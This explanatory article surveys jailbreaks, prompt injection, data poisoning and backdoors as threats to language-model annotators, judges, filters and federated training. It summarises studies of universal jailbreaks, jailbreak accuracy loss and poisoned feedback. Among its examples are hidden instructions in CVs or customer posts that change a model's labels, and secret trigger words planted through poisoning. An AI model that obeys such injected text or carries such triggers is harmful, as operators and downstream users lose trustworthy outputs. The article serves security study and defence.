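# Jailbreak prompts as a threat to systems built on language models and to collaborative training

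## How a prompt can affect a system built on a language model

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to produce text in reply to a written input, called the prompt. Companies that release such models usually add safety training, which makes a model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. In a chat window, a jailbreak produces an answer that one person sees. Many models, however, are part of a larger system, in which they write text, label data, score documents or filter requests. The software, dataset or later model that relies on their output is called a downstream system, and an attack on the model may or may not affect it.

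How much of a system an attack can reach depends on both the model and the software around it. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of threats to deployed systems, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) define an "LLM system" as all the components that put a model to use. These can include the user interface, the databases and the modules that process inputs and outputs.

### Four roles for a language model

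A generator writes text that people or programs use, such as a product description, a summary, computer code, or synthetic data (training data written by a model). Sometimes nobody reads the text first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that an application may put a model's output directly on a web page, or use it to build a command that a computer runs without human supervision.

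An annotator attaches labels to existing text. A judge scores, compares or ranks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) separates the two by where the text came from: a model acts as evaluator when it assesses another model's writing, and as annotator when it labels text that no model wrote. In practice judges also score human documents such as job applications, so the line is not strict. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge's task as a formula:

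R = P_θ(X_n, C)

Here X_n is the set of n items to assess, C is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples), P_θ is the model with its parameters θ, and R is the result. With one item the judge gives an absolute score or label, with two it picks the better one, and with more it produces a ranking. Although the formula separates the items from the instructions, the model receives both as one run of text, so an item that contains its own instructions can change R.

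A filter passes or blocks requests and answers. It is usually a safety classifier, a model that labels them as safe or unsafe. NIST warns that attackers can defeat these classifiers too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. A filter's mistake immediately lets harmful text through or blocks a harmless user.

Surveys draw the boundaries between these roles differently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) groups annotation and generation as "data construction", while Al Masoud and colleagues include labelling and removing noisy data among a judge's tasks. For security, how the output is used matters more than what the role is called.

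### A shop that labels customer posts

An online shop might use a language model as an annotator to label each customer review or message, for example as a delivery problem, faulty product or suspected fraud. The shop stores the labels beside the posts and retrains a small classifier on the labelled posts each month. This classifier, which only assigns labels and is cheaper and faster than the language model, determines which member of staff sees each new post. Customers can write anything in a post but have no access to the database, the language model's instructions or the training code.

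Real marketplaces use much the same arrangement. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (Kasliwal and Singh, 2026) describes one at eBay. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled product reviews and about 25,000 training conversations between buyers and sellers, sorting the conversations into 112 topics. Engineers then trained smaller models on those labels and deployed some of them. Label quality limits how accurate the small models can become, so domain experts audited the labels each time the engineers revised GPT-4o's instructions. The study concerns accuracy and speed and includes no attack, but its scoring method matters for security. Kasliwal and Singh scored the small models by their agreement with GPT-4o's labels. This score cannot reveal a consistent labelling mistake, because a small model that copies the mistake counts as correct.

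*LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) describes an advertising system with a counterpart to the monthly retraining. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro both label each training pair under the same written guideline. The system accepts a label when both models agree with high stated confidence, and human auditors relabel the pairs on which they disagree. A smaller model then does the live work, and the system uses the large model again only when the guideline changes or the small model needs retraining. Misleading two models is harder than misleading one, but a text that misled both in the same way would enter the training data without any person looking at it.

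### Four kinds of attack

A jailbreak targets the model's own safety training. NIST classes it as a direct prompting attack, meaning the attacker is the system's main user and submits the prompt personally. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), testers first send a model a plain harmful request (the seed prompt) and then a transformed version of it (the attack prompt). The jailbreak has worked if, for example, the model refuses a plain request for malware but answers the transformed one.

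Researchers began to count such prompts soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks, mostly from users' tags. Three people independently labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreak and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly. Of the 803 accounts that had posted a jailbreak, 632 had done so only once, which suggests a hobby more than a profession, though 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for over 100 days. The figures cover prompts that users of these platforms called jailbreaks and chose to share, and do not measure how often anybody used one or against what kind of system.

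In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that a model processes, and the model follows them instead of doing its operator's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may treat the text as an order. This can happen because a model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Database software can enforce such a boundary, which lets engineers prevent the older attack known as SQL injection. David C doubts that anyone will ever rule out prompt injection in the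 same way.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism. A jailbreak sent to a model that has no operator's instructions is not an injection, because there is nothing to override. An injection that makes a support bot recommend a competitor breaks the application's rules without bypassing the model's safety training. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for malware, but it gives the model no reason to refuse to label a complaint as praise. A dishonest customer of the shop who wants a wrong label therefore may not need a jailbreak.

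Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training samples to change what a model learns. The poisoning rate is the share of samples the attacker has added or altered. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, guidance from an open project on software security, describes a competitor who writes false documents for a model to train on, so that the model later repeats the falsehoods. The attacker needs influence over the training data but doesn't need to send the finished model a prompt.

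A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. Most backdoor attacks are a kind of data poisoning, and ordinary tests tend to miss them because the model behaves normally without the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

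*Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classifies poisoning and backdoors as attacks during training, and jailbreaks and injections as attacks at deployment. A prompt by itself does not change the model's parameters, so its effect can outlast the exchange only if another part of the system stores the output.

### How one attack can deliver another

Injection and jailbreaking can overlap in use. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) compares attacks on language models to the stages of a conventional computer intrusion, and treats injection as the step that gains entry and jailbreaking as the step that gains further privileges. For example, a model searching the web might read a page whose hidden text contains a jailbreak.

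An attacker can also plant a jailbreak by poisoning training data. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a common form of safety training in which people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns their preferences, and the language model is then trained to earn high rewards. The attacker, one of the people comparing answers, adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. When the attacker supplied 0.5% of the comparisons, the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers fell from 75% to 44% if the word was present. Corrupting the finished language model was much harder and required mislabelling around 5% of the data, although less was enough with longer training or a single harmful topic.

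A jailbreak can also lead to data poisoning. In a separate experiment on backdoors in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, Souly and colleagues used jailbroken models to write the harmful answers that served as poisoned samples. In the shop, a customer could poison the training data without direct access to it by hiding an instruction in a post that makes the language model assign the wrong label, which the shop then stores and trains on. OWASP lists prompt injection among the ways misleading data can get in.

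The literature does not always follow these definitions. The developer Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and Moia and colleagues still found the terms used interchangeably in much of the research they reviewed. Shen and colleagues list prompt injection as one technique within jailbreak prompts. Rando and Tramèr apply "jailbreak" to a change that an attacker makes during training. Other papers use the word for removing safety training by further training, which NIST treats separately as "fine-tuning circumvention". That last usage can mislead, because someone who can retrain a model controls its parameters and needs no clever prompt. The success of such an attack is therefore poor evidence about what a customer can do by writing a post.

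### Three steps from prompt to downstream harm

For a prompt to harm a downstream system, three things have to happen in order:

1. The adversarial text changes the model's output.
2. The system stores the changed output or acts on it.
3. Another system or model relies on what the first system stored or did.

The attack on the shop works only if the language model assigns a wrong label, the shop keeps it, and the monthly retraining on it changes the classifier's decisions. The model may ignore the hidden instruction, an auditor may discard the label, or the many correct labels may outweigh the false one. An attacker with direct access to the database could skip the language model, but that would be an ordinary break-in and would show little about prompts.

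For a single attempt, the chance of reaching the end of the chain is a product:

P(all three steps) = P(output changes) × P(system stores or acts on it, given the change) × P(another system relies on it, given both)

A high value for the first factor therefore sets only an upper limit on the product. However, an attacker can try many times, and one stored error may affect many later decisions. Defences can reduce any of the factors. NIST advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications so that output under an attacker's control does little damage. This provides protection at the second and third steps when the defence at the first has failed.

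Most published measurements concern the changed output. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce what the study defines as the attacker's intended result. Shen and colleagues counted a success only if the response answered the forbidden question, not if it merely described the topic. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues measured the share of texts in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German. A 90% rate in each of these tests would not represent the same danger, and neither rate would show whether any other system used the output.

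Reliance can also spread across organisations through federated learning, in which participants train a model together but keep their own data and send model updates to a server. The server combines the updates into one shared model by a fixed rule, called the aggregation, which is often a kind of average. If several shops trained their classifier this way, wrong labels in one shop's database would affect its update and therefore the model they all use.

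## Three views of how serious the threat is

Researchers largely agree on how these attacks work but not on how much damage they do beyond the model itself. The literature contains three positions, labeled here for convenience. On the contamination view, jailbreaks corrupt data and applications far beyond one conversation. On the limited-damage view, most attacks fail, or their results are too few or too poor to matter. On the training view, the serious danger comes from harmful training samples and dishonest participants in joint training, neither of which requires a jailbreak. Individual researchers argue for the contamination view and for much of the training view. The limited-damage view has no single advocate. It combines findings from separate studies, and some of the researchers behind them would reject it.

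### Contamination beyond the conversation

Chen and colleagues make the broadest claim. In their survey, whose current version covers research up to May 2026, they warn that jailbreaks could "potentially contaminate downstream data pipelines, evaluation benchmarks, and user-facing applications". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, so an error in one distorts every comparison that uses it.

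On this view, the weakness extends beyond any one product, because jailbreaks work on many models despite their safety training. A jailbroken model may write malicious text, such as malware, which makes its output unreliable as data. People share and adapt the prompts, as Shen and colleagues' collection showed, so many attackers can use what one person discovers. Attackers who adjust their methods can also get past filters. If a company then stores the output without reading it, nothing else prevents a bad answer from entering its records.

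Evidence supports each step, but the conclusion is an inference. The measures Chen and colleagues list for their main jailbreak studies are attack success rates, refusal rates, the quality of answers and how widely a prompt works. All of these concern the changed output, and none tracks what happens to it in a dataset or an application.

Joint training could extend the damage across organisations. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, consider allied countries that train a language model by federated learning. They warn that a single prompt injection could spread its effects throughout such a system, and describe four risks:

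- An attacker questions the shared model repeatedly to extract secrets, such as missile locations.
- A country uses the shared model but withholds its own data.
- An attacker introduces subtle reasoning errors about missions or equipment.
- An attacker spreads misinformation, which could hide warnings or mislead planners.

Lee and colleagues wrote a perspective paper, with no experiment or measurement. They support their warning about spread by citing work on backdoors in "in-context learning", where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. That setting differs from joint training. Their misinformation scenario also fits poorly with the paper's title. They define prompt injection as interference after deployment, in contrast to data poisoning, yet the attackers in this scenario alter training inputs, local datasets and model weights. The scenario is plausible, but it describes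 poisoning by a participant and so supports the training view at least as well.

### Attacks that fail or do little

One view is that the damage is limited because few attacks get past every barrier: the model, any filter or auditor, and the correct data that outweighs the bad in training.

The most systematic recent evidence on the first barrier comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in California. The team tested leading models from four companies in June and July 2026. The harmful requests covered five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The team collected 67 attack components, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

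The test had three rounds because running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much. The first round tried each attack on eight requests per domain, and the attack advanced in any domain where it worked on at least half. The second round used 24 new requests per domain with the same threshold. The last round used all 72 requests in the domain, and an attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

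| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the lowest cost for any domain as $24, for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5. The team found no universal jailbreak for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

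The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. For the two models where the search found no jailbreak, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because one might still exist. Even with no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for an uncertain proportion) includes true success rates of up to about 0.4%. The automated scoring probably made the counts too low. On 600 answers that humans also labeled, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks.

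Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which need more resources but can work better against strong defences. The Decoder reports that testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, so FAR.AI may have tested a better-protected version. Callahan (2026) reports in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

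Models can also be more vulnerable in longer conversations. Cisco tested 15 closed models (those whose parameters are not public) with single prompts and with attacks over several turns. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73% when attackers could continue the conversation. The rate for Anthropic's Claude models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%, while Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks over several turns better than single prompts. These results matter most for chatbots. They matter less for a shop's model that labels a customer's post once without replying, because the customer can't continue the conversation.

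In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's tests, Davies reported that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so the claim that strong models are harder to jailbreak is only partly right. Davies credited engineering investment instead. OpenAI, for example, says it used over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of computation on specialised chips) to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Grok's resistance also did not improve consistently from one version to the next. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

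Later results mostly show further improvement, but large gaps remain. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol despite that low refusal rate, probably because OpenAI counted the model's own refusals, whereas FAR.AI tested the model together with the filters around it. Anthropic says the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, are as robust as its predecessor's while blocking about 55% fewer requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The Grok result may be out of date, since F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, an undated vendor ranking based on different tests, places the newer Grok 4.7 third.

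The spread is even wider for prompt injection, which matters more to the shop. In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan published how often attackers took control of each model within 15 attempts. The rates ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nemotron is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's filters.

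Safeguards are also uneven across subjects. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* describes tests in which the evaluation firm Vals had models look for military targets in simulated drone images. GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to ordinary instructions and in 92% when the researchers presented the same task differently. The figures do not show whether the marked targets were correct, but they suggest that strong results on weapons and hacking requests may not carry over to other tasks. Labelling customer complaints is much further from those domains than drone warfare is.

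The other barriers have less direct support. The idea that jailbroken answers are often poor rests on the jailbreak tax, the fraction of its normal accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they cite research in which the tax disappears as models become more capable, and they warn developers not to rely on it. The dilution argument is that a few bad samples have little effect among many good ones. Souly and colleagues' experiment counts against this argument for backdoors, because larger models needed no more poisoned documents than small ones.

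The industry also tends to measure a jailbreak by what the attacker gains. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks on which capability gain matters most. A jailbreak scores zero for gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools. This makes sense for hacking, but a false label can send a fraud report to the wrong department without giving the attacker any new technical capability.

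FAR.AI itself reads its results less optimistically, concluding that an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. That is true of someone seeking weapons instructions, but a customer of the shop can only use the model the shop has chosen. For a downstream system, the differences between models are therefore mainly a reason to choose the model carefully.

The leaderboard also contains an example of jailbroken output entering a benchmark deliberately. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, to draft 180 technical requests and write the answers they used to build their scoring guides. Outside experts then reviewed the requests. A team that unknowingly collected such text would have no particular reason to arrange a review.

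### Danger in the training process

The core of the training view is that a jailbreak has to work each time someone uses it, whereas a change to a model's parameters affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. Chen and colleagues note that researchers often consider data poisoning the primary threat to language models. They cite work in which poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training tokens made a medical model's answers worse, and other work where the damage survived further training.

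One attack they describe, virtual prompt injection, shows why no hostile prompt is necessary. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model behaves as if an extra instruction were present whenever a certain subject comes up. With M for the clean model and M′ for the poisoned one, the attacker's aim is:

M′(x) = M(x ⊕ p) if x is in X_t, and M′(x) = M(x) otherwise

Here x is the user's request, X_t is the set of requests on the chosen subject, p is the attacker's instruction, and ⊕ means adding p to the request. In the survey's example, a model asked to analyse a politician's health plan responds as though the user had also asked for a negative description of the politician. The user's prompt contains nothing unusual for a prompt filter to detect.

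In joint training, the attacker may be one of the participants. *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists data poisoning, backdoors and model poisoning (altering the model update) among the main security threats from malicious participants. Such attacks can slow training or prevent it from settling on a stable model, reduce accuracy generally, or cause errors only on chosen inputs. A participant who controls an update does not need a jailbreak prompt to change the model's behavior. However, Jiang and colleagues expect poisoning to require more sophisticated methods with language models than in earlier federated learning, because the models are complex and text consists of separate words that an attacker cannot adjust by tiny amounts.

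These authors argue that training is a serious point of attack. The further conclusion that jailbreak prompts are unimportant by comparison comes from combining their work with studies in which an attacker succeeds without any jailbreak. The authors do not argue for that conclusion themselves, and Chen and colleagues plainly disagree with it. An attacker can also combine the two routes, as in the attack on the shop's labels, and false reports of jailbreaks could damage a detector that learns from those reports even if no jailbreak succeeded.

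### Where the views make different predictions

Six questions separate the three positions, and evidence exists on each of them:

1. Are answers obtained by a jailbreak accurate? Inaccuracy makes them less useful to someone seeking instructions, which favours the limited-damage view. In a dataset that nobody checks, however, wrong answers may do more harm than correct ones.
2. Do hidden instructions change labels and scores? The contamination view depends on this for annotators and judges, and tests of refusals to harmful requests cannot settle it.
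3. Does an attack persist after the exchange ends, in a system's memory or by passing between models? If it does not, the attacker has to repeat it for every new victim.
4. Do good samples dilute bad ones in later training? The answer may depend on whether the attacker wants a general loss of accuracy or a backdoor with a rare trigger.
5. Can the server in joint training detect a harmful update and repair the shared model? It receives updates without seeing the data behind them, so it has to distinguish an attack from a participant whose honest data is unusual.
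6. Do users come to harm, through misinformation or wrong decisions? A model can fail a security test without anyone acting on its output, and a single wrong decision can matter a great deal when someone does.

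## Whether answers obtained by a jailbreak are accurate

An attack success rate does not usually measure whether the model's answers were correct. Correctness is hard to check when the request is harmful. Only an expert can tell whether a weapon design would work, and outside researchers rarely have a version of the model without safety training for comparison. Without one, it is unclear whether the jailbreak caused a wrong answer or the model could not have answered correctly anyway.

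### Making a model refuse harmless questions

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both difficulties by using harmless questions with known answers. They measured each model's accuracy on the questions, made it refuse them, and then jailbroke it.

The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. The simplest was to give the model a standing instruction not to answer questions on a topic such as biology. They also fine-tuned models on questions paired with refusals. The third method relied on a model's existing safety training. The researchers used GPT-4o to reword school maths problems so that they concerned bombs or drug trafficking, while keeping the numbers and answers the same. Odd wording might cause mistakes by itself, so they also made a version about unicorns and magic potions and used its scores as the baseline.

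The study used five sets of questions:

- WMDP, from which the team took 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity
- GSM8K, from which it took 1,000 school maths problems
- MATH, competition problems sorted by difficulty
- EvilMath, the reworded problems about crime and weapons
- UnicornMath, the harmless counterpart of EvilMath

The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Their refusal rates varied. Under a standing instruction, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 99.6% of the GSM8K problems, but the 8-billion-parameter model refused only 69.5%. Claude refused 92.8% of the EvilMath problems without extra training.

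### The jailbreak tax as a formula

Let p be a question, y its correct answer, and A(f, p) the response of model f to p under attack A. The symbol ⊥ stands for a refusal. Nikolić and colleagues define three quantities:

Success rate = P[A(f, p) ≠ ⊥]

Accuracy given success = P[A(f, p) = y, given that A(f, p) ≠ ⊥]

Jailbreak tax = (base accuracy − accuracy given success) / base accuracy

A jailbreak counts as successful if the model gives any response other than a refusal, even an incorrect one. One passage in the paper instead requires a correct answer, but by that criterion the accuracy of successful jailbreaks would always be 100%.

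Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right. After researchers make it refuse and then jailbreak it, it answers 50 of them and gets 30 right. The success rate is 50%, and the accuracy given success is 30/50 = 60%. The jailbreak tax, which is the relative loss in accuracy, is (80 − 60)/80 = 25%, while the absolute loss is 20 percentage points. Writers often call both figures a "drop in accuracy", so a loss of 25% and a loss of 20 points can describe the same result.

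The tax excludes the 50 refused questions, although they matter to an attacker, who gets only 30 correct answers from 100 attempts. Excluding them can also distort the tax, because base accuracy is measured on every question and jailbroken accuracy only on those the model answered. If an attack works mainly on easy questions, the tax will look smaller than it should.

### Which attacks cost accuracy

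Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks. One adds an instruction that cancels the ban, and one fine-tunes the model to answer again. A many-shot attack puts a long series of example answers before the question. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for text that makes the model comply. MultiJail translates the question into another language. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request until the target model answers.

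When a standing instruction made the 70-billion-parameter Llama model refuse, an instruction cancelling it did not reduce the model's accuracy in biology or maths, and fine-tuning and the many-shot attack reduced it little. PAIR removed 91% of the model's accuracy on GSM8K. The model normally solved 93.9% of these problems, so it must have solved about 8% under PAIR. Nikolić and colleagues give the largest loss as 92% in their abstract.

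In the attacks that reduce accuracy only slightly, the model still receives the original question. Their small losses also show that the standing instruction to refuse did not cause the larger losses under other attacks. Rewriting and translation change the text the model works from, and a rewriting model may drop a detail or bury it in a story. The team told TAP's rewriting model to keep the core information, yet TAP still reduced accuracy on the hardest MATH problems by over 40%.

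Even an attack that usually preserves accuracy can produce a convincing mistake. In one EvilMath example, a many-shot attack led the model to give a detailed calculation with an answer of 7 kilograms instead of 20. The model had solved the unicorn version of the same problem correctly.

An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of how much it reduced the accuracy of answers. The many-shot attack preserved accuracy but got answers to fewer than 20% of the WMDP questions when the model had a standing instruction. PAIR and TAP got Claude to answer over 99% of EvilMath problems, and attacks on that set reduced accuracy by up to 26%. Ranking attacks by success rate could therefore put an attack that produces poor answers at the top.

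Losses in biology and maths are also hard to compare because guessing works better on multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy on WMDP, so a model that normally scores 79.2%, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama does, would show a tax of about 68% if it only guessed. Guessing a number in a maths problem would almost always fail, so the tax could be close to 100%.

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. The loss was about as high for the Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for the smaller ones, and it did not consistently increase with harder maths.

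### Smaller losses in stronger models

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about model strength in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They also ran Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before answering. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, including outside contributors to Anthropic's reward programme and government institutes. Nineteen of the 28 put the request into a cipher that the model must decode.

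All five benchmarks were harmless multiple-choice tests whose scientific content was close to the biological misuse that many of the jailbreaks were built for. They were GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult graduate-level science questions; the biology part of WMDP; the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT); and two parts of LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA on laboratory procedures and CloningScenarios on multi-step genetic work.

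The team measured relative loss as 1 − (jailbroken accuracy / normal accuracy). The jailbreak tax has the same form, but here accuracy covers every question in the benchmark, not only those the model agreed to answer.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: normal → jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: normal → jailbroken | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |
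| WMDP biology | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT text | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
| Mean | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

The jailbroken figures are averages over all 28 attacks. The mean accuracy loss was 20.4 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 points for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. CloningScenarios accounts for about two-thirds of the Opus 4.6 loss, and without it that model's mean relative loss would be about 3.5%. The strongest attack in the study barely reduced accuracy.

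Each accuracy in the table is the highest of ten scores, one for each prompting strategy. The team tried ten strategies with every jailbreak because an attacker who wants a good answer will try several ways of asking, such as requesting an explanation first or telling the model to check its own work. It did the same with the normal, unjailbroken questions. No strategy was best in more than about 20% of the 840 combinations of model, benchmark and jailbreak, so an attacker limited to one would often get worse answers. Some of the highest scores are also partly due to luck, though this affects both the jailbroken and the normal results. The results are best read as an estimate for a persistent attacker. A company that stored the reply to a single jailbroken request would probably have less accurate text.

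Model strength helped in this study but not in the earlier one, probably because the attacks differed. Zhu and colleagues applied every jailbreak by a fixed procedure, so the full question was always there for a model able to recover it. In GPQA transcripts, they found that accuracy closely followed whether the model had decoded the question (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 decoded ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. In PAIR, a second model may damage the question before the target receives it, for example by leaving out a number that even a strong target cannot recover. The Llama models are also much older, and neither study ran the other's full set of attacks on its own models.

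Zhu and colleagues tested only their own company's models, and they assume that accuracy losses on harmless biology carry over to harmful requests. Most of the 28 attacks no longer get past Anthropic's filters. The researchers still advise developers not to count on a loss of accuracy when arguing that a model is safe to release. One effective attack that causes little loss of accuracy is enough to support that advice, and the study includes one.

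### Reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy less on questions that mainly test knowledge than on questions that require reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning a benchmark needs, Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose, without a jailbreak, when models could reason before answering. The gain was 1 percentage point on WMDP biology and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all models, jailbreaks caused a relative loss in accuracy of 12.0% on WMDP biology and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

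The pattern was clear in the stronger models but absent in Haiku 4.5, which lost about a third of its accuracy on every benchmark. Haiku often failed to decode the question, so it never reached the reasoning. For models that do decode it, the authors suggest, but did not test, that handling the jailbreak uses capacity the problem also requires, and that small errors then accumulate over several steps. Five benchmarks are few for a correlation, and these differ in other ways. For instance, CloningScenarios questions become extremely long when encoded, and longer jailbreaks generally reduce accuracy more.

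In a preliminary experiment, the researchers tested jailbreaks on an agent, a model that works through a task by using tools and delegating to other copies of itself. The agent, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, attempted 30 open-ended biology tasks under each of nine jailbreaks. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks lowered that score by an average of 40%, or about 23 percentage points. The paper reports a smaller relative loss, 8–15%, for the same model on single questions.

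The 40% figure is a weak basis for predicting real attacks. Losses from individual jailbreaks ranged from under 2% to more than 75%. The team had adapted attacks designed for single questions, and the agent followed the cipher only part of the time, so a real monitor could have read much of its work. Even the attack that caused almost no loss on single questions caused a considerable loss here, apparently because its wording interfered with the task instructions, a problem a more careful attacker might avoid.

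### Evidence from newer models

Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, including Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Most published jailbreak tests of the newest models don't measure whether the answers are accurate. OpenAI counts refusals for GPT-6 Astra, and FAR.AI counts successful attacks for its leaderboard.

The nearest result comes from universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.6. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's article, OpenAI's system card reports that they worked during long tasks with tools and appeared to preserve the model's scores on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI says it has since reproduced and countered the specific attacks. The result covers only one model in one domain, but it suggests that the large loss in Anthropic's agent experiment came at least partly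 from attacks poorly suited to the task.

### Answers to requests that really are harmful

Accuracy is easy to score on harmless questions, but they make the test somewhat less realistic. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) instead checked answers to harmful requests. Their program uses a language model to split an answer into steps, search the web for evidence on each step, and check that the order makes sense. It then scores the answer from 0 to 1 on how far someone could achieve the stated aim by following it, and rejects any answer that scores 0.25 or below.

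The team applied it to 245 multi-step answers that four existing benchmarks had recorded as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench (51.0%), 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix (34.7%) and 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz (22.1%), but none of the 77 from JailbreakQR. The spread suggests that the rejection rate depends heavily on how carefully a benchmark's makers labelled success.

A model made these rejections, and no expert panel confirmed them. The program may also accept too many flawed answers. When Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 answers that models had written to look harmful but contain intentional errors, it accepted 42.2%. An ordinary language-model judge accepted 57.8%, and one widely used scoring method accepted 95.5%. The results also don't measure a jailbreak tax, because there is no record of what the same models would have answered without safety training.

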